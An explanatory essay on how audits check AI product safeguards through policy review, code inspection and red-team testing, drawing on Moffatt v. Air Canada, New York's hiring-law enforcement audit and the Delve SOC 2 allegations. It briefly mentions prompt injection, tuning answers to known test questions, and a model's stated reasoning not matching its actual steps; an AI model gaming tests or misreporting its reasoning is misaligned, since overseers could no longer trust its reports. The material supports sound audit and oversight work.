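# How audits check the safeguards of AI products: policy review, code inspection and red-team testing

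## What an audit of AI safeguards has to establish

An audit of AI safeguards examines whether the protections a company promises for an AI product exist and work. Most of these products are applications that run on large language models, such as chatbots that answer customers and agents that make bookings, purchases or refunds for them. The protections, which auditors also call controls, include software that stops invented answers, contract terms on customers' data, and plans for when something goes wrong. An auditor can check them by reading the company's documents, inspecting the product's code and settings, or attacking the product to see whether a protection fails, and a company can pass one of these checks but fail another.

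In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the airline's written policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full fare and applied within a week, but did not get the reduction. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, ruled that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all of it. The airline also relied on terms in its tariff but never produced the text, so Rivers rejected that defence.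 He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02.

An auditor who read only Air Canada's bereavement policy would have found nothing wrong with it. Asking the chatbot one question would have exposed the fault, but not its cause. Rune Kvist is a founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he describes the case as a hallucinated refund policy, meaning that a language model made it up. He may be right, but an out-of-date scripted reply would have looked the same to Moffatt, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The repair depends on the cause, and somebody has to look inside the product to find it.

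### Kinds of safeguard and kinds of evidence

Kvist sorts safeguards into technical, legal and operational ones. Technical safeguards are measures in the software itself. For example, a groundedness filter compares an answer with the source material given to the model, and blocks, corrects or flags the answer if the material does not support it. Legal safeguards are commitments in contracts and policies, such as a term that forbids a supplier from training its models on customers' messages. Operational safeguards are procedures that people carry out. The usual example is an incident response plan, which sets out in writing who does what, and how fast, when the product causes or nearly causes harm.

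The evidence also comes in three kinds:

- **Policy review** is the reading of policies, contracts, plans and records, to learn what a company has committed itself to and what it claims to do.
- **Code inspection** is the examination of source code, configuration, prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), permissions and logs, to learn whether a safeguard is present and in use.
- **Red-team testing** is a deliberate attempt to attack or provoke the product into failing.

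Computer security has a similar division with different categories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists three methods for assessing a control: examine, interview and test. Here, reading a policy and reading code would both count as examination, and talking to staff is a separate method. Interviews are also important in AI audits, mostly for finding out which documents and parts of the code to request.

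### A retailer's chatbot

Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-support chatbot on a language model that it rents from a larger AI company. When a customer asks a question, the software searches the retailer's policies on returns, warranties and delivery and gives the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The chatbot can also issue refunds through a connection to the payment system. The retailer promises that a groundedness filter checks every answer against those passages before the customer sees it. Its terms commit it to keeping each customer's data out of other customers' conversations. It also promises an incident response plan for cases such as a wrong payout or a leaked address.

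If the returns policy in the library allows 30 days to return a coat and the model drafts an answer that says 90, the filter should stop that answer. If the library holds last year's policy, the filter won't catch the error, because the wrong answer will match the library. The filter also doesn't control refunds, so the model can quote the policy correctly and still pay out the wrong amount. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, uses an unauthorised refund as its worked example. In that example, the evidence that a control is in place is the settings that specify which payment tools the agent may use, its transaction limits, and records of each use. A separate test then tries to make the agent exceed those limits.

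The commitment on customers' data is a legal safeguard that can only be implemented in software. A lawyer can judge whether the wording is binding, but how the retailer stores conversations and what the chatbot has permission to look up determine whether one customer's address can appear in another's chat.

An auditor of this product first has to settle which product version, tools, data and conditions the audit covers. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a configured deployment is under control, because the prompts, permissions and data connections come from the company that deploys it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, argues that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying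 model. Both points seem correct, which creates a difficulty for the retailer. Its auditor will rarely have access to the internals of the rented model, so the report on the chatbot has to state that it assumes the model itself is safe.

### Audit, evaluation, assurance, certification

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but the differences affect what a customer may infer from a report. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. They use verification to mean confirming whether one specific claim is true. An audit, which may draw on both, is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A team that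 sends 500 hostile prompts to the retailer's chatbot and reports the share that got through has carried out an evaluation, but not yet an audit, because it has not compared the result with what the retailer promised.

Assurance is the conclusion that others can rely on. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the word for any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, so a company can provide assurance about itself. AIUC defines it more narrowly, as an assessment of one deployment's controls by a competent function that is independent of the people who build and run the product. The narrower definition is more useful here because the value of the conclusion depends so much on who reaches it. A certificate, by contrast, ordinarily states that a product or company met a list of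 specified criteria. AIUC sells certificates but warns against treating one as equivalent to assurance about a given deployment. Neither assurance nor a certificate guarantees safety. Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "expectations gap" from financial auditing for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the more limited job the auditor took on.

### Five questions

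Rajiv Dattani, AIUC's other founder, described the company's audits to The Cognitive Revolution as a matter of asking what policies a company has, whether it has implemented the safeguards, and whether an auditor can verify that they work. Two more questions belong with these. A safeguard can exist in the code and be absent from the product that customers use, and a safeguard that worked in March can fail in June. The full chain is then:

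1. Did the company promise the safeguard?
2. Does the safeguard exist?
3. Does it run in the product that customers use?
4. Does it work?
5. Does it keep working?

The order of the questions matters because a "no" to one usually makes the later ones pointless. The first question deserves more attention than it may seem to, because some claims are too vague to test. The retailer commits to almost nothing by saying "We take steps to ensure accurate answers," but an auditor can disprove the claim that "a filter checks every answer against our policies before you see it."

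A filter can exist in the retailer's code and still fail to protect customers. An engineer may have switched it off to speed up replies, or it may cover the website but not the phone app. An auditor who tests the filter by itself and then passes the whole chatbot makes what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which means judging a whole system by one of its parts.

A safeguard can operate as intended without producing the desired outcome. In NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the assessor checks for both, as well as whether controls are implemented correctly. The retailer's filter can stop every answer that the library does not support, as intended, and customers can still get wrong answers because the library is out of date. An audit that checks only whether the filter operates as intended will miss this problem.

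An audit also has to establish whether safeguards keep working. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as companies adjust the model and the software around it and users change their behaviour. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, including a new model version, an edited prompt, new retrieval sources, added tools and higher transaction limits. By that list, a retailer that adds a holiday returns policy has changed its product, even if no programmer was involved. To limit the cost, AIUC proposes retesting only what the change affects, provided that the company can show that the rest stayed the same.

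Each kind of evidence reaches some of these questions and falls short on others:

| Question | Policy review | Code inspection | Red-team testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company promise it? | Yes; the contract, terms or plan contain the promise | No | No |
| Does it exist? | For a plan, yes; for software, only that the company claims so | Yes, for software | Indirectly, when the product blocks something |
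| Does it run in the product customers use? | Weakly, from records | Yes, if the auditor sees the live settings and logs | Yes, if the tests go to the live product |
| Does it work? | Can expose a badly drawn-up procedure | Can expose faults, but seldom how often the safeguard fails | Yes, against the attacks tried |
| Does it keep working? | From records of incidents and reviews | From logs and the history of changes | Only if the auditor repeats the tests |

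No single column of the table covers all five questions. An incident response plan also fits the table less well than a filter does, because it depends largely on people. Inspecting code or sending hostile prompts won't show whether anyone will respond to an incident.

### Design and operation

Financial auditors have long assessed a control's design separately from its operation. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing internal controls at companies listed in the United States, makes this distinction. A control has design effectiveness if it would prevent or catch the errors that matter when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if such people do operate it as prescribed in practice.

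The retailer's incident response plan is badly designed if only the head of payments is allowed to switch off refunds and the plan names no deputy, because nobody can act when she is unreachable. If the plan is sound but the support staff have never opened it, it fails in operation. Similarly, a filter is badly designed if it checks answers after the customer has read them. If it checks them beforehand but lets answers through unchecked under heavy traffic, it fails in operation.

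To assess a control's design, the PCAOB ordinarily accepts a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from beginning to end, asking questions and looking at documents. That is reasonable for a rule such as two signatures on every large payment, since a reader can work out from the rule what it will prevent. It works poorly for a filter that is a trained model, because nobody can tell from the code how many unsupported answers the filter will miss. Even the design of such a filter therefore needs a test. The PCAOB also expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on an individual, if the company's general IT controls are sound, but it counts complexity and judgement as factors that affect a control's risk. A groundedness filter is automated, but its task requires judgement on every answer, so an auditor should not give it the lighter treatment of other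 automated controls.

*AS 2201* has two further rules that carry over well to AI safeguards. First, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it is effective. A handful of wrong answers that slipped past the filter may be enough to show that the retailer's control is failing, while the same number of correct answers is only weak evidence that it works. Second, a control can count as effective despite some deviations. An auditor therefore needs to know before testing how many misses the retailer's promise allows, which is none in this case because the promise covers "every answer".

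### How financial auditors rank evidence

The PCAOB ranks four tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry (asking people), observation (watching people carry out the control), inspection of documents, and re-performance (the auditor carrying out the control independently). Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. If the retailer's chief engineer says the filter is on, the auditor knows what to check but still needs evidence from another test.

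A companion standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, ranks evidence by source. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence only from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Before relying on information the company produced, the auditor has to test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over it. A spreadsheet of blocked answers that the retailer exports from its own logs is company-produced information, so the auditor needs a way to check that no rows are missing. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB (2025) extends a similar duty to electronic information that a company received from outside and passes on to the auditor. For the chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a security report that the model's supplier gives the retailer and the retailer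 passes on to the auditor.

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* notes that observation covers only the moment it takes place, and that people may act differently because someone is watching. A larger quantity of one type of evidence cannot make up for its poor quality, so an auditor cannot fix weak inquiry evidence by collecting assurances from more managers.

The standard requires evidence to be relevant as well as reliable, and relevance depends on the claim, so the three kinds of evidence about AI products have no fixed ranking from documents up to attacks. The signed contract is the best possible evidence of what the retailer promised about customers' data, but it is almost worthless as evidence that the data are kept separate. Red-team testing, like re-performance, gives the auditor a first-hand result, but that result may not apply more widely. *AS 1105* states this limit for financial records: when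 an auditor selects specific items to test, the results cannot be projected to the whole population. Similarly, if 4 of 200 chosen attacks get past the filter, the share of customers who receive invented answers is not necessarily 2%. It could be far lower, because few customers attack a chatbot, or higher, if the auditor didn't think to ask about warranties.

The kinds of evidence will sometimes conflict. The retailer's documents may describe a filter on every answer while the live settings exempt conversations in Spanish. *AS 1105* requires an auditor who gets inconsistent evidence from two sources to do the further work needed to resolve the conflict, and then consider how it affects the rest of the audit. Here the auditor would test the chatbot in Spanish and find out who exempted those conversations and whether they exempted anything else.

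## The case for relying on documents, and the record of policies that did not match practice

Some safeguards exist only as documents. Suppose the retailer's contract with its model supplier forbids the supplier to train on customers' messages. Any forbidden training would happen on the supplier's computers, where the retailer's auditor has no access, and hostile prompts sent to the chatbot would be unlikely to reveal it. The clause protects customers because it gives the retailer grounds to sue or leave the supplier. To judge this safeguard, an auditor has to read it closely. A clause that allows training "to improve the service", or that binds the supplier but not its subcontractors, may forbid very little.

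Compliance lawyers and the auditors who certify companies' management systems can point to many safeguards that are themselves documents, such as the written notices that Illinois and Connecticut require from employers. Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has required employers to tell employees that they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to disclose in writing what a hiring tool is for and what personal data it analyses, but does not require them to test the tool for bias. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) advises employers to manage such tools through governance, testing and notices, rather than treat them as a one-off technology purchase.

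A company also uses documents to settle who is responsible for what, such as who may stop all refunds at two in the morning. A red-team test covers one version of one product, while a policy can cover everything the retailer runs, including products it has not built yet. An example is a rule that nobody may connect a language model to the payment system without a spending limit.

Courts and regulators can also hold a company to a promise it has put in writing. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most capable models, requires the largest of them to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The retailer is far too small for SB 53, but ordinary consumer law applies to it. New York City prohibits deceptive practices in the sale of consumer goods and services, and its Department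 of Consumer and Worker Protection can issue subpoenas and sue for restitution and civil penalties. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, advises companies that serve New Yorkers to inventory their customer-service chatbots, because the department has proposed rules on these chatbots and has begun to enforce existing law more aggressively. If the retailer advertises a filter on every answer but has switched the filter off for Spanish, the department can use the advertisement as evidence against it.

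This legal argument is the best one for relying on documents, but a cautious lawyer will advise the retailer to keep its promises vague, because vague promises are so hard to disprove. A reviewer who looks only for contradictions between promises and practice will find fewer at a company that promises almost nothing.

### How a policy review proceeds

The reviewer begins with a list of criteria and looks for gaps in the documents. The criteria may come from a law, a standard or a contract, and turning any of these into a checklist takes judgement. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes how its authors did this for New York City's law on hiring software, which requires, at a minimum, a calculation of whether the software favours some racial or gender groups over others. They drew their criteria partly from the law's text and partly from their own experience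 as auditors, and added sections on governance and risk assessment. A reviewer of the retailer's incident response plan might ask whether it defines an incident, sets time limits, and covers wrong refunds as well as leaked addresses.

The reviewer next checks who approved the plan and when. A plan is a draft until someone with authority signs it. Even a signed plan may be out of date. If the retailer approved its plan in January and let the chatbot start issuing refunds in April, the plan probably doesn't cover refunds. The reviewer also records which version was in force, so that nobody can later swap in a better one.

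The plan should name an owner for each task, and the reviewer checks the names against a current staff list. Large companies often assign tasks to a job title instead, so a task still has an owner after someone resigns, but not if a reorganisation abolishes the post.

The reviewer then compares the internal documents with the company's public statements. The retailer's website promises a check on every answer, but its engineering specification might require the check only for web chats in English. The reviewer can find that contradiction without reading the code. Certifiers take such contradictions seriously. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, in which the certification company LRQA explains its audits to customers, includes in its definition of a major nonconformity any situation that raises significant doubt about whether the organisation can meet its public commitments.

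So far the reviewer has learned only what the company intends. The last step is to sample records that show whether staff followed the procedure. If the policy requires a manager to approve every change to the chatbot's prompt, the reviewer gets a complete list of changes, picks some at random, and asks to see the approval for each. The reviewer needs to pick the sample because a company that chooses its own examples will choose good ones.

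Sample size also matters. If managers skipped the approval for 5% of changes, a random sample of 25 would contain no skipped approvals about 28% of the time (0.95 to the power of 25). The reviewer would need 59 records to bring that chance below 5%. LRQA warns its customers that, because auditors work from samples, finding no problem in an area does not prove that there is none.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

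ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes it jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, describes it as the first of its kind (ISO, 2023). A company that adopts it sets policies and objectives for AI, assesses the risks, chooses controls to address them, checks the results and makes corrections.

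Certification takes two visits. At LRQA, the Stage 1 visit usually lasts two days. The auditor interviews senior managers and reads the AI policy, the risk assessment, the list of chosen controls, the assignment of roles, and the records of the company's internal audits. In Stage 2, the audit team examines whether the company has put all this into practice, which includes testing some controls on a sample. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, divides the work in much the same way, reviewing documents and the design of controls in Stage 1 and their implementation and effectiveness in Stage 2. If LRQA's auditor finds a major nonconformity, the company must correct it before receiving the certificate, while a minor one requires only a plan for correction. LRQA then normally returns every six months, looks at incident reports and customer complaints among other things, and renews the certificate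 after three years.

An auditor who follows LRQA's procedure does look at practice, so it is unfair to call the standard a paper exercise, but the auditor looks mostly at what managers and staff do. ISO states that the standard offers a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The retailer could in principle hold a certificate while its filter missed a third of the unsupported answers, if it had measured the problem, recorded the risk and set a date to improve. A customer would therefore be wrong to treat the certificate as a verdict on the chatbot. Under ISO/IEC 42006, ISO's rules for certifiers, a company that wants a mark of conformity on an AI product needs a product certification scheme, which can use the management-system certificate as one input (ISO, 2025).

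### What a SOC 2 report covers

Companies that sell software to other companies are more likely to show them a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. A licensed accountant examines the controls that a company has placed on its customers' data, using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The report can address security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but the company decides which ones to include. Many companies buy a report because a contract with a business partner requires it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026).

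A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date. One example is METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and it holds confidential data about models that their developers have not yet released. The accounting firm Insight Assurance examined METR's testing platform and concluded that METR's description matched the platform as it stood on 1 August 2025, and that the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's security commitments "if its controls operated effectively". The firm gave no opinion on whether the controls operated effectively.

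The report also states its limits. METR selected the criteria, listed its own controls and identified its own risks. The report covers only security, one of five possible subjects. The accountants did not examine Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, and assumed that Amazon had suitable controls. METR addresses that gap by reading Amazon's audit reports at least once a year, so confidence in METR's report depends partly on Amazon's. The examination also excluded the separate environments where METR's developers try things out.

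A Type 2 report covers a period, usually several months, and also concludes whether the controls worked during it. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), a model for accountants, the auditor reports on the company's description of its system, the design of the controls and their operating effectiveness. The accounting firm KPMG adds that the examination reveals deviations from the intended design. Type 2 is therefore much stronger evidence for a buyer than a Type 1 report. If the retailer claims that managers check every quarter who can see customers' conversations, the accountant has to look for evidence of those checks.

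Neither type would necessarily cover the groundedness filter. The retailer could include it by choosing processing integrity as a subject and listing the filter among its controls, but a buyer would have to read the report to find out whether it had. If the filter were included, the accountant would test it against the retailer's own description, and "the system checks answers before display" is much easier to meet than "the system stops unsupported answers".

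### The New York hiring-law audit

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires companies to produce documents about AI, and the state has since checked how well the city reviews them. The law applies to employers that use software to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. Each year they must have the software independently audited for bias and post a summary online. They must also tell candidates that they use the software. The audit centres on impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of applicants from the most successful group and 20% from another, the second group's ratio is 0.5.

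The city's rules leave much else to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they do not specify how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect, how to interpret it, or whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline. They also checked 32 companies with posted bias audits that the department had already reviewed. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential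 violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, sort the potential violations into problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting.

This is a good design because two teams judged the same companies against the same law, so the difference in their findings must come from how they judged. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports the Comptroller's explanation that the department used neither its own enforcement workbook nor the experts available in the city's technology office. Cunningham and Witt infer that the department's review criteria had gaps.

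The 17 are potential violations. The department declined to investigate all of them, so nobody knows how many would be confirmed, and one company may account for several. The figure also doesn't show how many employers in the city obey the law, because all 32 companies in the group had posted an audit. An employer that used such software and posted nothing could not have been included.

Three quarters of the test calls to the hotline about hiring software never reached the department, and in one case the caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department mostly waited for complaints before acting, and it had received very few.

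In its reply, the department denied there was evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited a lack of resources. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the technology office and to use interviews and demonstrations of the software, but it refused to study why complaints were so rare. WilmerHale reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities.

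### The Delve allegations

Delve is a start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company mass-produced audit results, fabricated evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without real scrutiny, and told clients they were fully compliant when they had skipped major requirements. The accusations drew on leaked draft reports. The software vendor Captain Compliance writes in *The Delve Scandal* that the analysis covered 494 SOC 2 reports and that Delve's packages cost as little as $6,000 to $15,000.

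According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the charges include that audit conclusions were generated before the observation period ended, and that reports marked controls as effective without evidence of access reviews, logging or incident response tests. If the first charge is true, the reports were worthless as Type 2 reports, which must assess whether controls worked throughout the observation period.

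Delve denies this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. The company says it does not issue reports, because independent licensed auditors test the controls and sign the opinions. It says the reports resemble one another because clients adopt standard sets of controls. It also says the pre-filled board minutes and policies that DeepDelver described as fake evidence are templates, which customers are responsible for reviewing and correcting.

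Parts of this answer are reasonable. Similar controls do produce similar text, and a template for minutes is a forgery only if someone files it as the record of a meeting that never took place. The answer is weaker on the order of events. Delve says that customers receive a draft report to edit and that the auditors test the controls afterwards. This could be innocent, because in a SOC 2 report the company itself writes the description of its system, as METR did, but not if the draft already contained the auditor's test results, which is what the leaked files are supposed to show. The dispute is about what was in those drafts and when, and whether the auditors then did any testing of their own.

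Accountants had worried about this market before the allegations. In the Journal of Accountancy's February article, Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, described reports from high-volume providers as "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". O'Brien is not neutral, because Schellman competes with those providers, but the AICPA shared the concern. In May it issued new guidance to peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes the guidance without naming Delve. Under the guidance, a firm whose engagements have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests is not following professional standards. Because one file often won't reveal this, a reviewer who sees warning signs should compare several, often about five, from different partners at the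 firm. Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) is more pessimistic and treats the affair as a symptom of the gap between what a report states and what happens inside a vendor.

### Were these failures of document review?

Defenders of document review can reply that the reviewing was done badly in both cases. The city read the bias audits carelessly. If DeepDelver is right, Delve's auditors never sampled the records that a Type 2 report requires. A competent reviewer would have caught both problems, so the remedy is to do the last step of the policy review properly.

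The case for relying on documents is largely correct for the 32 companies in New York. The state auditors found their 17 potential violations mostly by reading, and a careful reader can spot a summary missing from a website or a bias audit by someone who isn't independent. But an auditor couldn't establish whether the published impact ratios were right without the data behind them.

The hotline is a harder case for those who defend relying on documents. Timko and Schmidt note that most of the test calls were never recorded as complaints about hiring software. A reviewer sampling the department's complaint records would have missed those calls, however large or careful the sample. The state auditors found the fault because they called the hotline themselves. Similarly, if the retailer's support staff log a wrong refund as an ordinary billing query, a sample of incident records will omit it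 and show every incident handled according to policy.

Whether sampling would have exposed the problems alleged at Delve depends on which allegation is true. It would expose missing evidence at once, because an auditor who asked for the March access review would find that there wasn't one. It would do much less against fabricated evidence, because invented board minutes look like real ones. An auditor can check for fabrication by asking the directors whether they met. The auditor can also take access records straight from the system that generated them instead of from a compliance platform, which is already a form of code inspection.

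A record can also be complete and genuine but give the auditor too little information. Suppose the retailer's policy requires an engineer to test the groundedness filter every month. The auditor samples six months and finds six signed forms, each marked "passed". The engineer did run the tests, but used the same twenty questions about returns each time. The auditor could not learn from the forms that the tests never included a question about warranties.

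## The case for inspecting code, configuration and logs

An auditor who opened the engineer's file of test questions would have immediately seen what the signed forms left out. People who want auditors to inspect the system itself cite cases like this one, where a record is accurate but the important detail is in the code.

Sometimes only the code can show whether a safeguard exists. If the retailer's chatbot answers 500 test questions correctly, a filter may have stopped several bad drafts, or there may be no filter and the model happened to make no mistakes. A tester outside the system can't tell which, but an auditor with the code can search for the filter.

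Reading the code also shows how a product handles situations that no tester tries. Suppose an engineer found the filter too slow on long texts and made the software skip it for answers of more than 2,000 characters. Testers who get only short answers will never trigger this exemption, but someone reading the code can find it in a single line. Finally, auditors can use code to explain a failure, whereas nobody outside Air Canada could explain its chatbot's answer to Moffatt.

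### The argument against testing only from outside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for this position at length in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They define black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. White-box access also lets an auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and the values it computes on the way to an answer, and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers material such as source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. As of early 2024, the publicly known voluntary outside audits of the leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access.

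Casper and colleagues object that a language model accepts far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about the inputs they didn't test. Black-box auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately, such as its input and output filters. If the retailer's chatbot gives a wrong answer, an outsider can't tell whether the filter missed the error or never received the draft. A developer who knows the test questions can change the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Even an honest developer learns little about how to fix a problem from a list of bad outputs.

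Much of the paper is about the model itself. With the weights, for example, an attacker can calculate which changes to a hostile message will make it more effective, instead of trying variations blindly. The retailer can't give its auditor that kind of access because it rents its model, but it can share its own code, settings, prompts and logs. Casper and colleagues make more modest claims for these, saying that they help auditors design tests, spot likely problems and trace faults to their source. Those claims probably understate the value of this material for a product like the retailer's, because most of its safeguards are ordinary software, which an auditor can often check by reading the code.

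*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later the same year, argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Its main argument is that an auditor can attribute the result of a black-box test to the system with certainty, while other evidence is less conclusive. This is a serious point, because an answer on the screen is something the product did, while a line of code that calls the filter is evidence of what the product would do if the retailer ran that version with those settings. But the paper concedes that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer follows good practice, and that auditors often need more. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have black-box access.

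The idea has since gained support. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues, including Casper, proposed giving auditors of the leading developers deep access to non-public information and using automated monitoring to catch settings that drift after the audit. For products like the retailer's, AIUC-1 already includes inspection. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for the standard, describes it as the only certification that requires an accredited auditor to review production code, configuration and logs and then tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. Sensiba sells these audits, so its claim that AIUC-1 is the only such certification deserves some caution.

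### Following one question through the system

An inspection should start from a promise, in this case that a filter checks every answer against the retailer's policies before the customer sees it. The auditor takes one question, such as "Can I return a coat I bought in March?", and follows it through the code with one of the retailer's engineers present. Financial auditors use the same method, which they call a walkthrough.

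The website passes the question to a chat service, which searches the policy library, combines the passages it finds with the prompt, and sends everything to the model's supplier. When a draft answer comes back, the service should run it through the filter before showing it on the screen. After tracing this route, the auditor searches the rest of the code for others. The phone app may have its own chat service, and a tool that drafts email replies may call the model directly. If the code sends answers to customers from seven places but calls the filter first in only six, the promise is false and the auditor knows where it fails.

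The auditor finds each place where the code calls the filter and checks what the software does with the result. Developers often introduce a filter in a trial mode that logs the result but shows the answer regardless, and they may forget to turn that mode off. The auditor also checks when the filter runs, because many chatbots display words as the model produces them, and a filter that needs the complete answer may finish after the customer has read it.

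The filter may also be slow or unavailable, and the code has to specify what happens then. The auditor might find this:

```
try:
    verdict = check_answer(draft, passages, timeout=0.8)
except Timeout:
    verdict = "supported"
```

If the filter takes longer than 0.8 seconds, the software treats the answer as supported, and the customer sees it unchecked. Engineers call this failing open. A filter that fails closed would hold the answer back and perhaps pass the customer to a member of staff. Failing open can make commercial sense, because a chatbot that stops answering on the busiest day of the year loses sales. But the retailer can't also promise to check every answer. Testers who send their questions when traffic is low will probably never see the filter time out.

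Next the auditor looks for switches and exemptions. Companies keep many settings outside the code so that staff can change them quickly. The value in the code is often just a default, so the auditor needs the values from the live system. The exemption for Spanish conversations might be one entry in a list of languages. If the retailer keeps a history of changes, the auditor can find out who added the entry and when, which testing the product in Spanish would not reveal. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), auditors should review how live settings reach the application and confirm that access to them is restricted. The settings listed there include guards against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read.

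These checks are useful only if customers are using the version the auditor inspected. To confirm this, the auditor can use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. The auditor watches the retailer build the product from the code under review, then compares the fingerprint of the result with that of the program on the live servers. Two builds of the same code can differ in trivial details such as the date, so the retailer first has to make its build process produce identical files each time. Some cloud hardware can also issue a signed statement of which program it has loaded, so the auditor doesn't have to take the retailer's word. Prompts and live settings are often stored outside the program and need their own fingerprints. The retailer cannot fingerprint the rented model, which the supplier may change on its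 own servers.

Last, the auditor compares the code with the production logs. Suppose the logs for one week contain 100,000 answers sent to customers but only 97,400 verdicts from the filter, so 2,600 answers have no verdict. If 2,100 of those were in Spanish and 400 followed timeouts, the auditor has confirmed both faults and knows how many answers each one affected. The other 100 probably took a route that the auditor missed.

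This comparison is possible only if the retailer logs the right information. The Cloud Security Alliance wants auditors to look for logs that record each call to the model and the software's version number. AIUC's longer list includes the passages retrieved, each use of a tool and its result, the permissions exercised, and any human override. AIUC advises against relying on the model's own account of its reasoning, because that account may not match the steps the model took. If the chatbot paid a refund and explained that the parcel had arrived damaged, the auditor should look for the damage report.

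### Keeping customers' data apart

The retailer has promised to keep each customer's data out of other customers' conversations. Whether an auditor can verify this by reading depends on how the retailer built the product. Suppose a customer called Ana asks where her parcel is, and the chatbot has to look up her order.

A database rule can keep other people's orders out of Ana's chat. Every order carries a customer number. When Ana logs in, the server attaches her number to the session, and the database returns only the orders with that number. If the model queries the database for every order in Lisbon, it receives only Ana's orders there. A hostile customer may get the model to send any query, but the model cannot change the rule.

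A competent auditor can verify this safeguard from the code and settings. Besides reading the rule itself, the most important check is where the customer number comes from. If the model enters it, rather than the login system, an attacker can get the model to enter someone else's, and the database will return that person's orders. The auditor also checks which account the chatbot uses to connect, since databases often exempt administrators from such rules, and whether copies of the data are stored elsewhere. To save money, the retailer might store Ana's answer to "Where is my parcel?" and reuse it for the next person who asks, who would then see her address.

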